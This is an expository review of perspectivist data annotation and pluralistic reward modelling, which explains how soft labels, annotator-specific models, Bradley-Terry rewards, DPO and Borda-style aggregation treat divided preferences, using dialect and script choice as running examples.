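Basile and colleagues think perspectivism is useful even for tasks that people regard as objective. They cite a study in which agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they don't recommend the strong form for everything. They place tasks on a spectrum by how much people's judgments agree, and suggest finding a task's position before choosing a method. Grammar judgments fall at different points on this spectrum. Practically everyone rejects "The washed needs car", so one label is enough, but "The car needs washed" divides people by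 region.

### What each technique learns from a six-four split

Strong perspectivism begins with publishing every annotator's label, usually with an anonymous ID. All the other techniques require these separate labels. The easiest way to train on them is to enter each sentence once per label, which needs no special software. For example, a developer might enter "The car needs washed" ten times, marked "unacceptable" six times and "acceptable" four times.

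Training on a *soft label* achieves much the same in one step. The soft label is the split itself, 0.6 to 0.4. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "unacceptable". With a gold label, training tries to minimize

−log *q*

which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1, so the model learns to be certain. With the soft label, training tries to minimize

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. The model learns that the sentence is contested and how evenly, but not who is on which side. A regional split and ten people guessing would look the same to it.

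To learn who is on which side, a developer can give each annotator a separate *output head*. A shared network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and ten small final layers, the heads, each predict one person's answer. The head for Ann, a Pittsburgher, learns to accept "needs washed" and, after enough similar sentences, should also accept "The dog needs walked". If Ann labeled only a handful of sentences, though, her head has little training data. A project with thousands of annotators also needs thousands of heads.

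A *learned vector* for each annotator reduces this problem. In one version, the model adds Ann's vector to the sentence's vector, and a classifier shared by all annotators makes a prediction from the sum. Annotators who label similarly end up with similar vectors, so what the model learns from Ann also improves its predictions for Bob, whose vector is close to hers. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) uses the annotator's ID differently. A small network converts the ID into slight adjustments to each layer of a larger model, whose own weights stay fixed. This method performed about as well as earlier ones while training far fewer parameters. With a large language model, a developer can also put some of Ann's past answers into the prompt.

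Other methods use the speaker's group, such as region, age or ethnicity, to predict labels. Suppose five of the ten speakers come from Pittsburgh, and four of those five accept the sentence while the other six speakers reject it. A model given each speaker's region learns an acceptance rate of 80 percent for Pittsburgh and zero for elsewhere. It can then predict how a Pittsburgher who has never labeled anything would label the sentence, which a model that relies on IDs can't do.

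*Jury learning*, one of the methods Xu and Jurgens review, uses individual and group information to predict how particular people would vote, and lets the developer choose the make-up of the jury. A jury of ten Pittsburghers would accept "needs washed" by about eight to two, while a jury drawn in proportion from the whole United States would reject it almost unanimously. The model is the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of jury largely determines the result.

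### Scoring without a right answer

Counting correct answers doesn't work as a score when a sentence has no single correct label. Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions for models that learn from annotators' disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of score that the organizers used in the third edition.

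One type of score compares the predicted split with the actual split. For yes-or-no labels, the organizers add up the differences for each answer. If 60% of annotators chose "unacceptable", a model that gives it a probability of 100% is off by 0.4 on each answer, for a distance of 0.8. For ratings on a scale, they measure how far votes would have to move to turn the predicted split into the actual one, so if the annotator gave a 6, guessing 5 produces a smaller error than guessing 1. The other type scores predictions for individual annotators. For yes-or-no labels, it is the share of annotators whose answer the model got wrong. The table applies both types to "needs washed", and lower scores are better.

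| Prediction | Distance from the actual split | Individual answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reject it | 0.8 | 40% |
| Four accept it, but the model picks four who rejected it | 0 | 80% |
| All five Pittsburghers accept it and the others reject it | 0.2 | 10% |

A model can therefore predict exactly how the votes split and still be wrong about how most individual annotators voted. When the split is 60/40, a model that always predicts the majority label gets six in ten individual answers right, and it does better when the split is more lopsided. Ignatev and colleagues point out that most annotators agree with the majority on much of the existing data, so a model trained only on gold labels sometimes beats the specialized models.

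Researchers must also choose how to average the scores. If one annotator labeled 910 sentences and nine others labeled ten each, a score that pools all the labels depends almost entirely on the first person. Scoring each annotator separately and averaging the results gives all ten equal weight. The choice matters for small speech communities, whose members are likely to contribute few labels.

### Results of the 2025 competition

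Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the third LeWiDi. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase (whether two questions mean the same thing) and inference (whether one statement follows from another). The next table shows how well three leading systems predicted individual annotators' labels, compared with always giving the most frequent label. The numbers for irony and inference are error rates. Those for sarcasm and paraphrase are the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a share of the rating scale.

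| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The gains were large for paraphrase and inference, where the same four annotators labeled nearly everything and wrote explanations that all three systems used. Irony was much harder. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, got 28.9 percent of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the number of annotators made the task harder, since 506 people labeled the irony data in nine languages. A dialect project would probably resemble the irony task more than a task where four people explain every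 choice.

Opt-ICL fine-tunes a language model and then puts as many of a person's past labels into the prompt as possible. These examples brought large gains, while demographic information added almost nothing. Another team, which used a smaller model, did benefit from including annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Past answers to similar sentences may already reveal most of what a model could infer from someone's background. Every annotator in the competition's test set also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well the systems predict labels from people outside that data, who make up most of a chatbot's users.

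### Conforming and unusual annotators

Perspectivist methods are supposed to help people whom a majority vote ignores, but they predict those people's labels less well than other people's. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who labeled the same text differently. If four of ten annotators accept a "needs washed" sentence, each of them disagrees with six of the nine others and scores 0.67 on it, while each annotator who rejects it disagrees with four of the nine and scores 0.44.

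Within a dataset, the algorithms' errors rose with this score. For an annotator whose score was one standard deviation above average, the squared error was higher by 0.025 times the squared length of the rating scale. When both labels and predictions are yes or no, that means about 2.5 more mistakes per hundred predictions. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference.

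Part of the result is almost guaranteed, because three of the 15 algorithms only predict averages, and an average of other people's ratings is bound to fit dissenters worse. But the result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms, including the one that predicts averages. They did not test large language models that receive a person's past labels in the prompt, as the LeWiDi winner did, so the best current systems may behave differently.

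In a general pool of annotators, a speaker of a minority variety is unusual whenever the variety affects the label. The finding therefore suggests that a model may predict standard speakers' judgments well and predict the same judgments for everyone else. This danger may be smaller for dialects than for unusual opinions in general. Ann disagrees with most people, but she agrees with her neighbors and follows a regular rule of grammar that a model can learn. No method could predict annotators who disagree with everybody because they are careless, and the disagreement score doesn't distinguish them from speakers like Ann.

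It also depends on who else is in the pool, because Ann is ordinary among Pittsburghers. Recruiting more speakers of her variety so looks like a better remedy than asking her for more labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders could get better predictions by writing guidelines that increase agreement. That would be poor advice for dialect data, because a guideline that told everyone to judge by Standard American English would improve the scores by removing the disagreement the researchers set out to keep.

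### Mostly offense, rarely grammar

Very little of this evidence comes from judgments about varieties of language. Frenda and colleagues list 21 perspectivist datasets, of which 11 concern hate speech, abuse or other toxic or pejorative language. Others cover humor, book reviews, arguments and images. In the dataset closest to grammar, annotators labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on. Few of the 21 include any information about the annotators.

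Xu and Jurgens list 24 datasets that do report such information, including some of the same ones. Twelve deal wholly or partly with offensive, abusive or toxic language, and three with irony or sarcasm. The 46 datasets that Lowmanstone and colleagues used are mostly about emotion, toxicity, humor and politeness. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the previous LeWiDi, which covered only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. None of these collections includes annotators' judgments of whether a sentence was acceptable or which variety suited an occasion.

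EPIC, a collection of 3,000 online exchanges, makes it possible to compare speakers of different Englishes because its 74 annotators came from Australia, India, Ireland, Britain and the United States. But they labelled irony, not whether the wording was valid in their own variety of English. In the Arabic competition NADI 2024, annotators did judge whether tweets were valid dialect, which shows that researchers can collect such labels on a useful scale.

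Results about offense may not carry over to grammar. Whether a joke offends someone depends on mood, politics and experience, while a person who accepts "needs washed" will very likely accept "needs fixed", so individual judgments of grammar could be easier to predict. But people's statements about grammar often reflect what they learned at school instead of how they talk, as Labov found in New York, and a model would learn to predict those statements rather than people's actual speech.

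### Objections and replies

Some disagreement is error. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25 percent of the time across four tasks. On yes-or-no questions, an error rate of about 15 percent per answer would produce that much inconsistency. At that rate, a sentence that all ten speakers really reject would still get four or more acceptances about 5 percent of the time, so several hundred sentences in a dataset of 10,000 like it would look contested. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, adds that variation can also result from hard working conditions. Annotation is often repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and labels that result from fatigue don't express a perspective. He complains that perspectivists defend annotators' opinions while leaving these conditions as they are.

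Researchers can remove some errors without removing dissent. They can include items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, such as "The washed needs car", and exclude people who accept them. They can also ask annotators for reasons. For the inference dataset in LeWiDi, four annotators explained each of their labels in a sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. All four then judged whether each explanation supported its label. Explanations may also help models predict labels. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* that a score for predicting these annotators' labels rose from 70.5 to 93.9 out of 100 when they added explanations, though with only four annotators and 50 test items. For dialect, the choice of judges matters, because judges who have never heard "needs washed" might dismiss "People say this at home", which is an excellent reason to accept the construction.

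Another objection is that members of a demographic group do not all agree. Predicting an individual's judgment from the group's average is a version of the *ecological fallacy*. In the invented example, a model given only people's region will mispredict the fifth Pittsburgher's judgment. Fleisig and colleagues report that gender, age and education often predict disagreement poorly, while people's social media use and views on online toxicity greatly helped predict how they labeled hate speech. They also describe Venezuelan image labelers whose apparent errors arose because some words cover a slightly different set of objects in Spanish than in English, which no standard demographic question would have revealed. Xu and Jurgens warn that a model may fall back on stereotypes when data on a group are sparse.

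The best reply is to use the group only as a starting point. In *partial pooling*, a model begins with the Pittsburgh average for a new Pittsburgher and moves away from it as that person supplies labels. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods work roughly this way. Researchers can also group annotators by how they label instead of where they come from. Basile and colleagues cite an experiment on hate speech in which such clusters helped reveal the annotators' social backgrounds. For dialect, researchers using these clusters would not have to decide in advance who counts as a speaker. They would also have less need to collect personal details, which can easily identify someone in a small community.

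Keeping every view can also legitimize prejudice. Suppose two of the six speakers who reject "needs washed" do so because they think it sounds ignorant. Strong perspectivism preserves their labels, and a model with a vector for each annotator will learn to reproduce their disdain. Valette argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A sincere label is evidence about the annotator, and recording it makes discrimination "visible, measurable and computable" without fighting it.

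Majority voting handles the same prejudice worse, because it can make a prejudiced label the official one and discard the record of who chose it. With separate labels, a developer can at least look for the prejudice and give it less weight. Developers can keep every label without counting them all equally. Fleisig and colleagues note that people differ in how much they know about a matter and in how much a model's decisions affect them, and a plain average ignores both. For the dataset Brexit-HS, researchers had three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three people of Western background label the same tweets, so that others could study the targets' view of hate speech separately.

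Valette makes an exception, relevant to grammar, for annotators who report a linguistic norm. He thinks their labels can be true or false as well as sincere or insincere, because the variation reflects how people perceive the norm and not their personal sensibilities. This is another reason to ask annotators narrow questions. Someone who dislikes "needs washed" can still correctly answer "Do people where you live say this?", but "Is this acceptable?" could lead them to combine the norm and their distaste in a single label.

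The hardest objection to answer is that describing a disagreement doesn't settle what to do about it. Xu and Jurgens observe that most research on fairness in this field measures gaps between groups without specifying which outcome would be fair. A grammar checker either underlines "needs washed" or leaves it alone, even if its developer knows exactly who accepts it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that models typically give one output however many opinions went into them, and that researchers have few ways to judge that output except by its similarity to the majority label. Perspectivist data gives a developer more options. The checker could follow the user's region, or flag the phrase only in a job application. But the ten labels support both of these policies, and the policy of siding with the six, equally well.

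## What a reward model does with a divided community

Developers can keep every annotator's label, as perspectivists recommend, and still lose the disagreement when a reward model reduces the labels to a single score for each reply. If 60 percent of a community prefers one script and 40 percent prefers another, how often users see each script depends on how the labels are converted into scores and how strongly training pushes the chat model toward high-scoring replies.

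### From votes to scores

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a reward, *r*, and that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

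Suppose annotators see the same Serbian answer in both alphabets, and 60 percent choose Latin. The best-fitting rewards for the two versions differ by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this point the reward model still represents the split correctly.

Next, the developer trains the chat model to earn high rewards. To stop it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, the developer also penalizes it for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version from the end of supervised fine-tuning. A setting called β controls the strength of this penalty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the formula for the best possible result:

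new probability of a reply = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same result. With two scripts, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of writing Latin by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. The table shows how often the trained model would write Latin.

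| β | Reference model writes Latin half the time | Reference model writes Latin a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, almost every reply follows the usage that a modest majority prefers. The rows use the same votes and differ only in the strength of the penalty. The result also depends on the reference model, especially for dialects. If the reference model writes African American English (AAE) in one reply out of 10,000, and 60 percent of annotators prefer AAE, training at β = 0.1 raises the share to only about 0.6 percent.

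A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training discards the split even earlier, so no choice of β can recover the 40 percent.

Setting β to 1 looks fair because the replies then match the votes, but it gives users their preferred script less often than ignoring the minority and always writing Latin. The model has no information about which users prefer which script, so those who want Latin get it 60 percent of the time and those who want Cyrillic get it 40 percent of the time. Overall, 52 percent of replies are in the user's preferred script, compared with 60 percent for a model that always writes Latin. The script also changes unpredictably from one reply to the next.

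Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a reward model learns from many prompts at once, so these percentages indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect. They also give every vote equal weight, although some people may care much more than others.

### When the smaller group cares more

Imagine a service that can reply in script A or script B. Sixty percent of its users read both and choose A nine times in ten. The other 40 percent struggle to read A and choose it once in a hundred times. The share of all choices that go to A is

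0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.544

A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives A a reward that is higher by ln(0.544 ÷ 0.456), or 0.18. If the reference model writes A half the time and β = 0.1, the chat model would write A about 85 percent of the time.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to each group separately gives a different picture. The larger group prefers A by ln 9, or 2.20, and the smaller group prefers B by ln 99, or 4.60. Averaged over all users, the difference is

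0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60 = −0.52

so B is better on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. In this example the mythical user slightly prefers A, although no actual user has a slight preference for anything.

More comparisons will not expose the mistake if the labels are anonymous, because a community in which every person chose A 54.4 percent of the time would produce the same data. In that community, A really would be better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to a wide class of assumptions about how people choose.

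Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student may miss out on the money for college.

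But calling B "better on average" requires two assumptions. The first is that consistent choices reflect strong preferences. A copy editor who picks *color* over *colour* every time may not care much about it, while someone torn between two scripts may care a great deal about both. The second is that a unit of reward is worth the same to everybody. If a unit for the larger group is worth more than about 1.4 units for the smaller one, A is better, and no record of choices can show how the units compare. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, which makes it possible to average them but assumes that nobody has more at stake than the scale allows.

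A developer choosing between scripts can partly avoid comparing how strongly people feel by testing what they can read. Someone who can't read a reply loses all of its content, while someone who only dislikes its alphabet can still understand it. Testing would help with Punjabi, where many readers know only one script, but not with Serbian, where most people can read both. It also guards against giving strong feelings too much weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a small faction with fierce views about an alphabet would otherwise outweigh a large, easygoing majority.

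### Ranking replies by their average wins

When there are more than two replies, a pooled reward model ranks them by *Borda count*, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. This voting rule here scores each reply by how often it wins on average against the others. The result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that there is plenty of data.

Suppose the Serbian annotators also see a Cyrillic version with spelling mistakes. The 60 percent who prefer Latin rank the Latin version first, correct Cyrillic second and misspelled Cyrillic last. The other 40 percent rank correct Cyrillic first, misspelled Cyrillic second and Latin last.

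| Reply | Wins against Latin | Wins against correct Cyrillic | Wins against misspelled Cyrillic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct Cyrillic | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Misspelled Cyrillic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Latin beats both other replies head to head, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, but correct Cyrillic gets the highest reward because it wins every comparison with misspelled Cyrillic. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose the Condorcet winner among the known weaknesses that reward models inherit from Borda. If the third reply had been misspelled Latin, Latin would have come out well ahead. A developer could therefore accidentally change which script wins by collecting more bad examples of one than of the other.

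Shirali and colleagues checked how often something similar would happen with real opinions. They estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys and calculated how a Borda ranking would change if some answer options appeared in comparisons more often than others. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23 percent of the appearances from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. The questions covered topics such as buying an electric car, but the arithmetic would be the same for scripts.

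Borda can also favor a compromise that few people really want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group loves long summaries, an equally large group loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favors medium ones. A mixture of dialect and standard could win the same way if each side preferred it to the other side's first choice. But if both sides thought the mixture sounded false, it would lose most comparisons, and the model would not learn it.

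Annotators who understand the system have a reason to lie. In the Serbian example, those who want Latin could claim to prefer misspelled Cyrillic to correct Cyrillic. Correct Cyrillic would drop to an average of 40 percent, and Latin would win with 60. Paid annotators may have little motive to lie about how long a summary should be, but people who volunteer because they care about their language might have a motive to lie about it.

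Some of the loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Suppose that when one reply is as good as possible for people and the other is as bad as possible, they pick the better one about 99 percent of the time. If each person supplies a single comparison, even the best method can end up with only about 40 percent of the best achievable average utility. When choices are at least this reliable, the usual methods have distortion at least about twice as high, and it can be far higher if the chat model must also stay close to a reference model.

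The method with the best guarantee is *Nash learning from human feedback*. It finds a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average, so a model trained with it would write Latin in the three-reply example, whatever misspelled versions the annotators saw. But in a plain 60 to 40 split with no reference model to stay close to, the model would write Latin every time. It would also use script A in the earlier example, even though some users can barely read it.

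Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the pooled ranking does match average utility when people's choices differ only through random noise that follows the same distribution for every reply. How much these problems matter in practice therefore depends on whether annotators disagree because of noise or because they want different things.

### Divided labels in practice

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two public datasets whose creators had kept the individual labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where the preferences were all slight.

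The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, in 38 percent of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting differences were a cause in 20 and 32 percent, and ambiguous requests in 20 and 22 percent. Mistakes in the replies accounted for 14 and 24 percent, so most of the disagreement came from what people wanted rather than from annotators overlooking errors. In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about refusals.

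The listed causes of disagreement don't include dialect or script. People may still disagree about these, but annotators seldom get two replies that differ in either, so the disagreement would rarely show up.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets, and the models scored divided pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. The gap was still 1.22 points when annotators were divided, and 1.34 when those on each side had strong preferences. This model was trained on combined labels, but reward models trained on every individual label could not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones either.

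This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a 60 to 40 split a small gap but describes a pair whose split the reward model has already learned. For a new pair, the reward model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree, and ordinary training gives it little help with that.

Language models that judge replies have the same problem. The judge in the study picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1 percent of those they agreed on. When a request was ambiguous, it gave replies covering several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for replies that asked the user to clarify. A chatbot that asked whether the user wanted Latin or Cyrillic script might well score lower for asking, and a developer who relied on such scores would then train it not to ask.

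Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when developers preserve disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity and other qualities. They trained seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o mini to score the models' outputs.

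| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Picked one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though it also leaves a single number per reply. Perhaps keeping every rating helped mostly because it preserved how toxic people found a reply, which a majority vote partly discards. The version trained only on unanimous ratings also had much less data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of replies.

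The result is harder to apply to dialect. The researchers could call one method better because they treated less toxicity as an improvement. Nobody can score models on "less Cyrillic" or "more AAE" without first deciding which usage is better. An experiment on scripts would have to measure something else, such as how many readers in each group were satisfied with the output.

Some disagreement may result from forcing people to choose. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three replies to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They marked each reply as acceptable or not, rather than picking the best one. The paper's opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

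For 79 percent of prompts, more than one reply had majority support, meaning at least two of the three people accepted it. Choosing only the most accepted reply for each prompt made the first of the three positions look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two. But replies in the three positions had majority support for 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.

Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that Malaysians bring several legitimate points of view to such questions. The 79 percent is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted about 65 percent of all replies, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same pattern in around 80 percent of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended a losing reply on local or practical grounds. The prompts concerned values and culture, and the researchers didn't train a reward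 model.

Asking whether each reply is acceptable would still be worth trying with scripts, because many Serbs might accept both alphabets and only slightly prefer one. If they were forced to choose, they could split 60 to 40 even if hardly anyone minded which alphabet was used, and training at a low β would turn that split into 98 to 2.

### Recording how far people differ

A developer who wants the scores to reflect disagreement can begin with soft labels such as "60 percent chose Latin", which require several annotators per pair but no information about who they are. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent the disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. A small gap could then mean that two camps disagree strongly or that nobody has much of a preference. The chat model's training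 treats both cases the same way, and at β = 0.1 it still magnifies a gap of 0.41 into near-total dominance for one script.

Another approach gives each reply a *mean* reward and a *variance*, a measure of how widely people's opinions of it spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method, along with a version that predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the chance that someone prefers A is

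Φ((mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A dialect reply that some people love and others hate could have the same mean as a bland standard reply but a much larger variance.

Zhang and colleagues improved this method by training on all the labels, including ties and slight preferences. They tested whether it could tell pairs of replies that strongly divided people from pairs they agreed on, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The improved version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a related model that predicted the full range of HelpSteer2 scores reached 0.65. The improved version also predicted which reply people preferred as well as ordinary reward models did. However, it would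 still miss many divided pairs, and the disputes it learned from were about things like length and refusals.

A more basic problem with the variances is that comparisons alone can't establish how much people differ in absolute terms, however many a developer collects. A 60 to 40 split fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, but it fits a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10 equally well. Fang and colleagues proved that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means.

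The solution in the same paper is to ask two more questions about each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These *anchors* fix the scale, with "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1. If 84 percent of people find a standard reply acceptable and 16 percent find it good, its mean is 0.5 and its spread (the square root of the variance) is also about 0.5. If 60 percent find a dialect reply acceptable and 40 percent good, its mean is again 0.5, but its spread is about 2. People could split evenly between the two replies in a direct comparison, and only the anchors would show that opinions of the dialect reply vary four times as widely.

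In the experiments, the anchors came from existing reward models and language models acting as judges. With MultiPref as training data, the best version chose the right reply 82.1 percent of the time on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.7 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels. Some of the gain may come from information already in those outside models. Using models to supply the anchors is risky for dialect, because if a judge scores AAE lower, its bias becomes part of the scale. People who know the dialect would have to answer the anchor questions instead.

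A developer who has an accurate variance must still decide how to use it. One option is to avoid divisive replies by scoring each reply as its harshest critics would. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed helpfulness judgments with harmlessness judgments. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A cautious version, which used only the bottom 1 percent of each reply's predicted scores, did so for 13.4 percent and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

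With dialect, the same caution would probably make the model use more standard language. Suppose the dialect reply's scores have a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 2, and the standard reply's have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The dialect reply does better on average, but at the tenth percentile it scores about −2.0 and the standard reply about −0.1, so the cautious rule would choose the standard reply. A rule meant to protect minorities from offense would remove a minority's own way of writing because other people react badly to it.

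### Knowing who chose what

Methods that record only the spread of opinion don't show who holds which opinion. Shirali and colleagues examined how much a developer gains from knowing this. Even linking two choices made by the same anonymous person helps, because it shows whether people who choose Latin once tend to choose it again. From such links, a developer can estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO's error.

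If a member of every group labels every pair, a developer can recover the average reward for equally large groups by training only on pairs where all the groups agree. Take one person from each of the groups in the earlier example. Both choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and both choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. B wins the unanimous cases by 11 to 1, which correctly reflects the smaller group's stronger preference. But the two people disagree 89 percent of the time, and the developer must discard all of those labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, any training method of this direct kind must do the same to find the right average.

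Training a separate reward model for each group avoids the waste. The developer can average the groups' rewards or apply whichever one fits the user. This takes more computing and storage, and it requires sorting people into groups. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), a program sorted people by which replies they preferred. Accuracy in predicting choices rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

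This was a small simulation with 60 artificial raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical replies. The paper attributes the original gap to a majority outweighing minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so group size can't explain it. The pooled model did worse than chance, so it was an easy baseline to beat. Real dialect speakers would also be harder to sort into groups than raters programmed to prefer one style.

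Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within groups such as women, conservatives and Black participants ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate reward for "AAE speakers" would average the preferences of those who want AAE from a chatbot with the preferences of those who find it insulting, and most replies would again follow the larger side's preference.

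In another approach, the chat model itself uses information about the user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much this can help in a simple case. Half of the users get a utility of 1 from one reply and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any model that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while a model that has each user's group as input achieves 1.

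People usually belong to several groups at once. A user might be a student, live in western Norway and write Nynorsk, and training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require over a thousand models. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns from all the groups together, using one comparison per person. Its guarantee for each group, measured against the best option for that group, is nearly as strong as the one pooled training can give for the whole population. The total number of comparisons needed grows slowly as groups are added, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so a guarantee for 1 percent of users takes ten times as many comparisons as one for 10 percent.

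The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. Under pooled Nash learning, the worst-served group would have gained 28 percent on average by switching to the single mix of coffees that suited it best. Under the new method, it would have gained only 8 percent. Coffee was a convenient test because the researchers knew everyone's actual ratings, which preference datasets rarely include. To use the method for a chatbot, the developer must know the groups both during training and when the chatbot answers. If knowing the groups doesn't help predict which script people want, the method guarantees no more than pooled training does.

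A developer who can give everyone only one policy might instead maximize the reward of the worst-off group. If each group gets a reward of 1 for replies in its own script and 0 for replies in the other, this rule splits replies evenly between the scripts. The split is the same whether the groups are 60 and 40 percent of users or 99 and 1 percent, which some people will see as fair and others as absurd.

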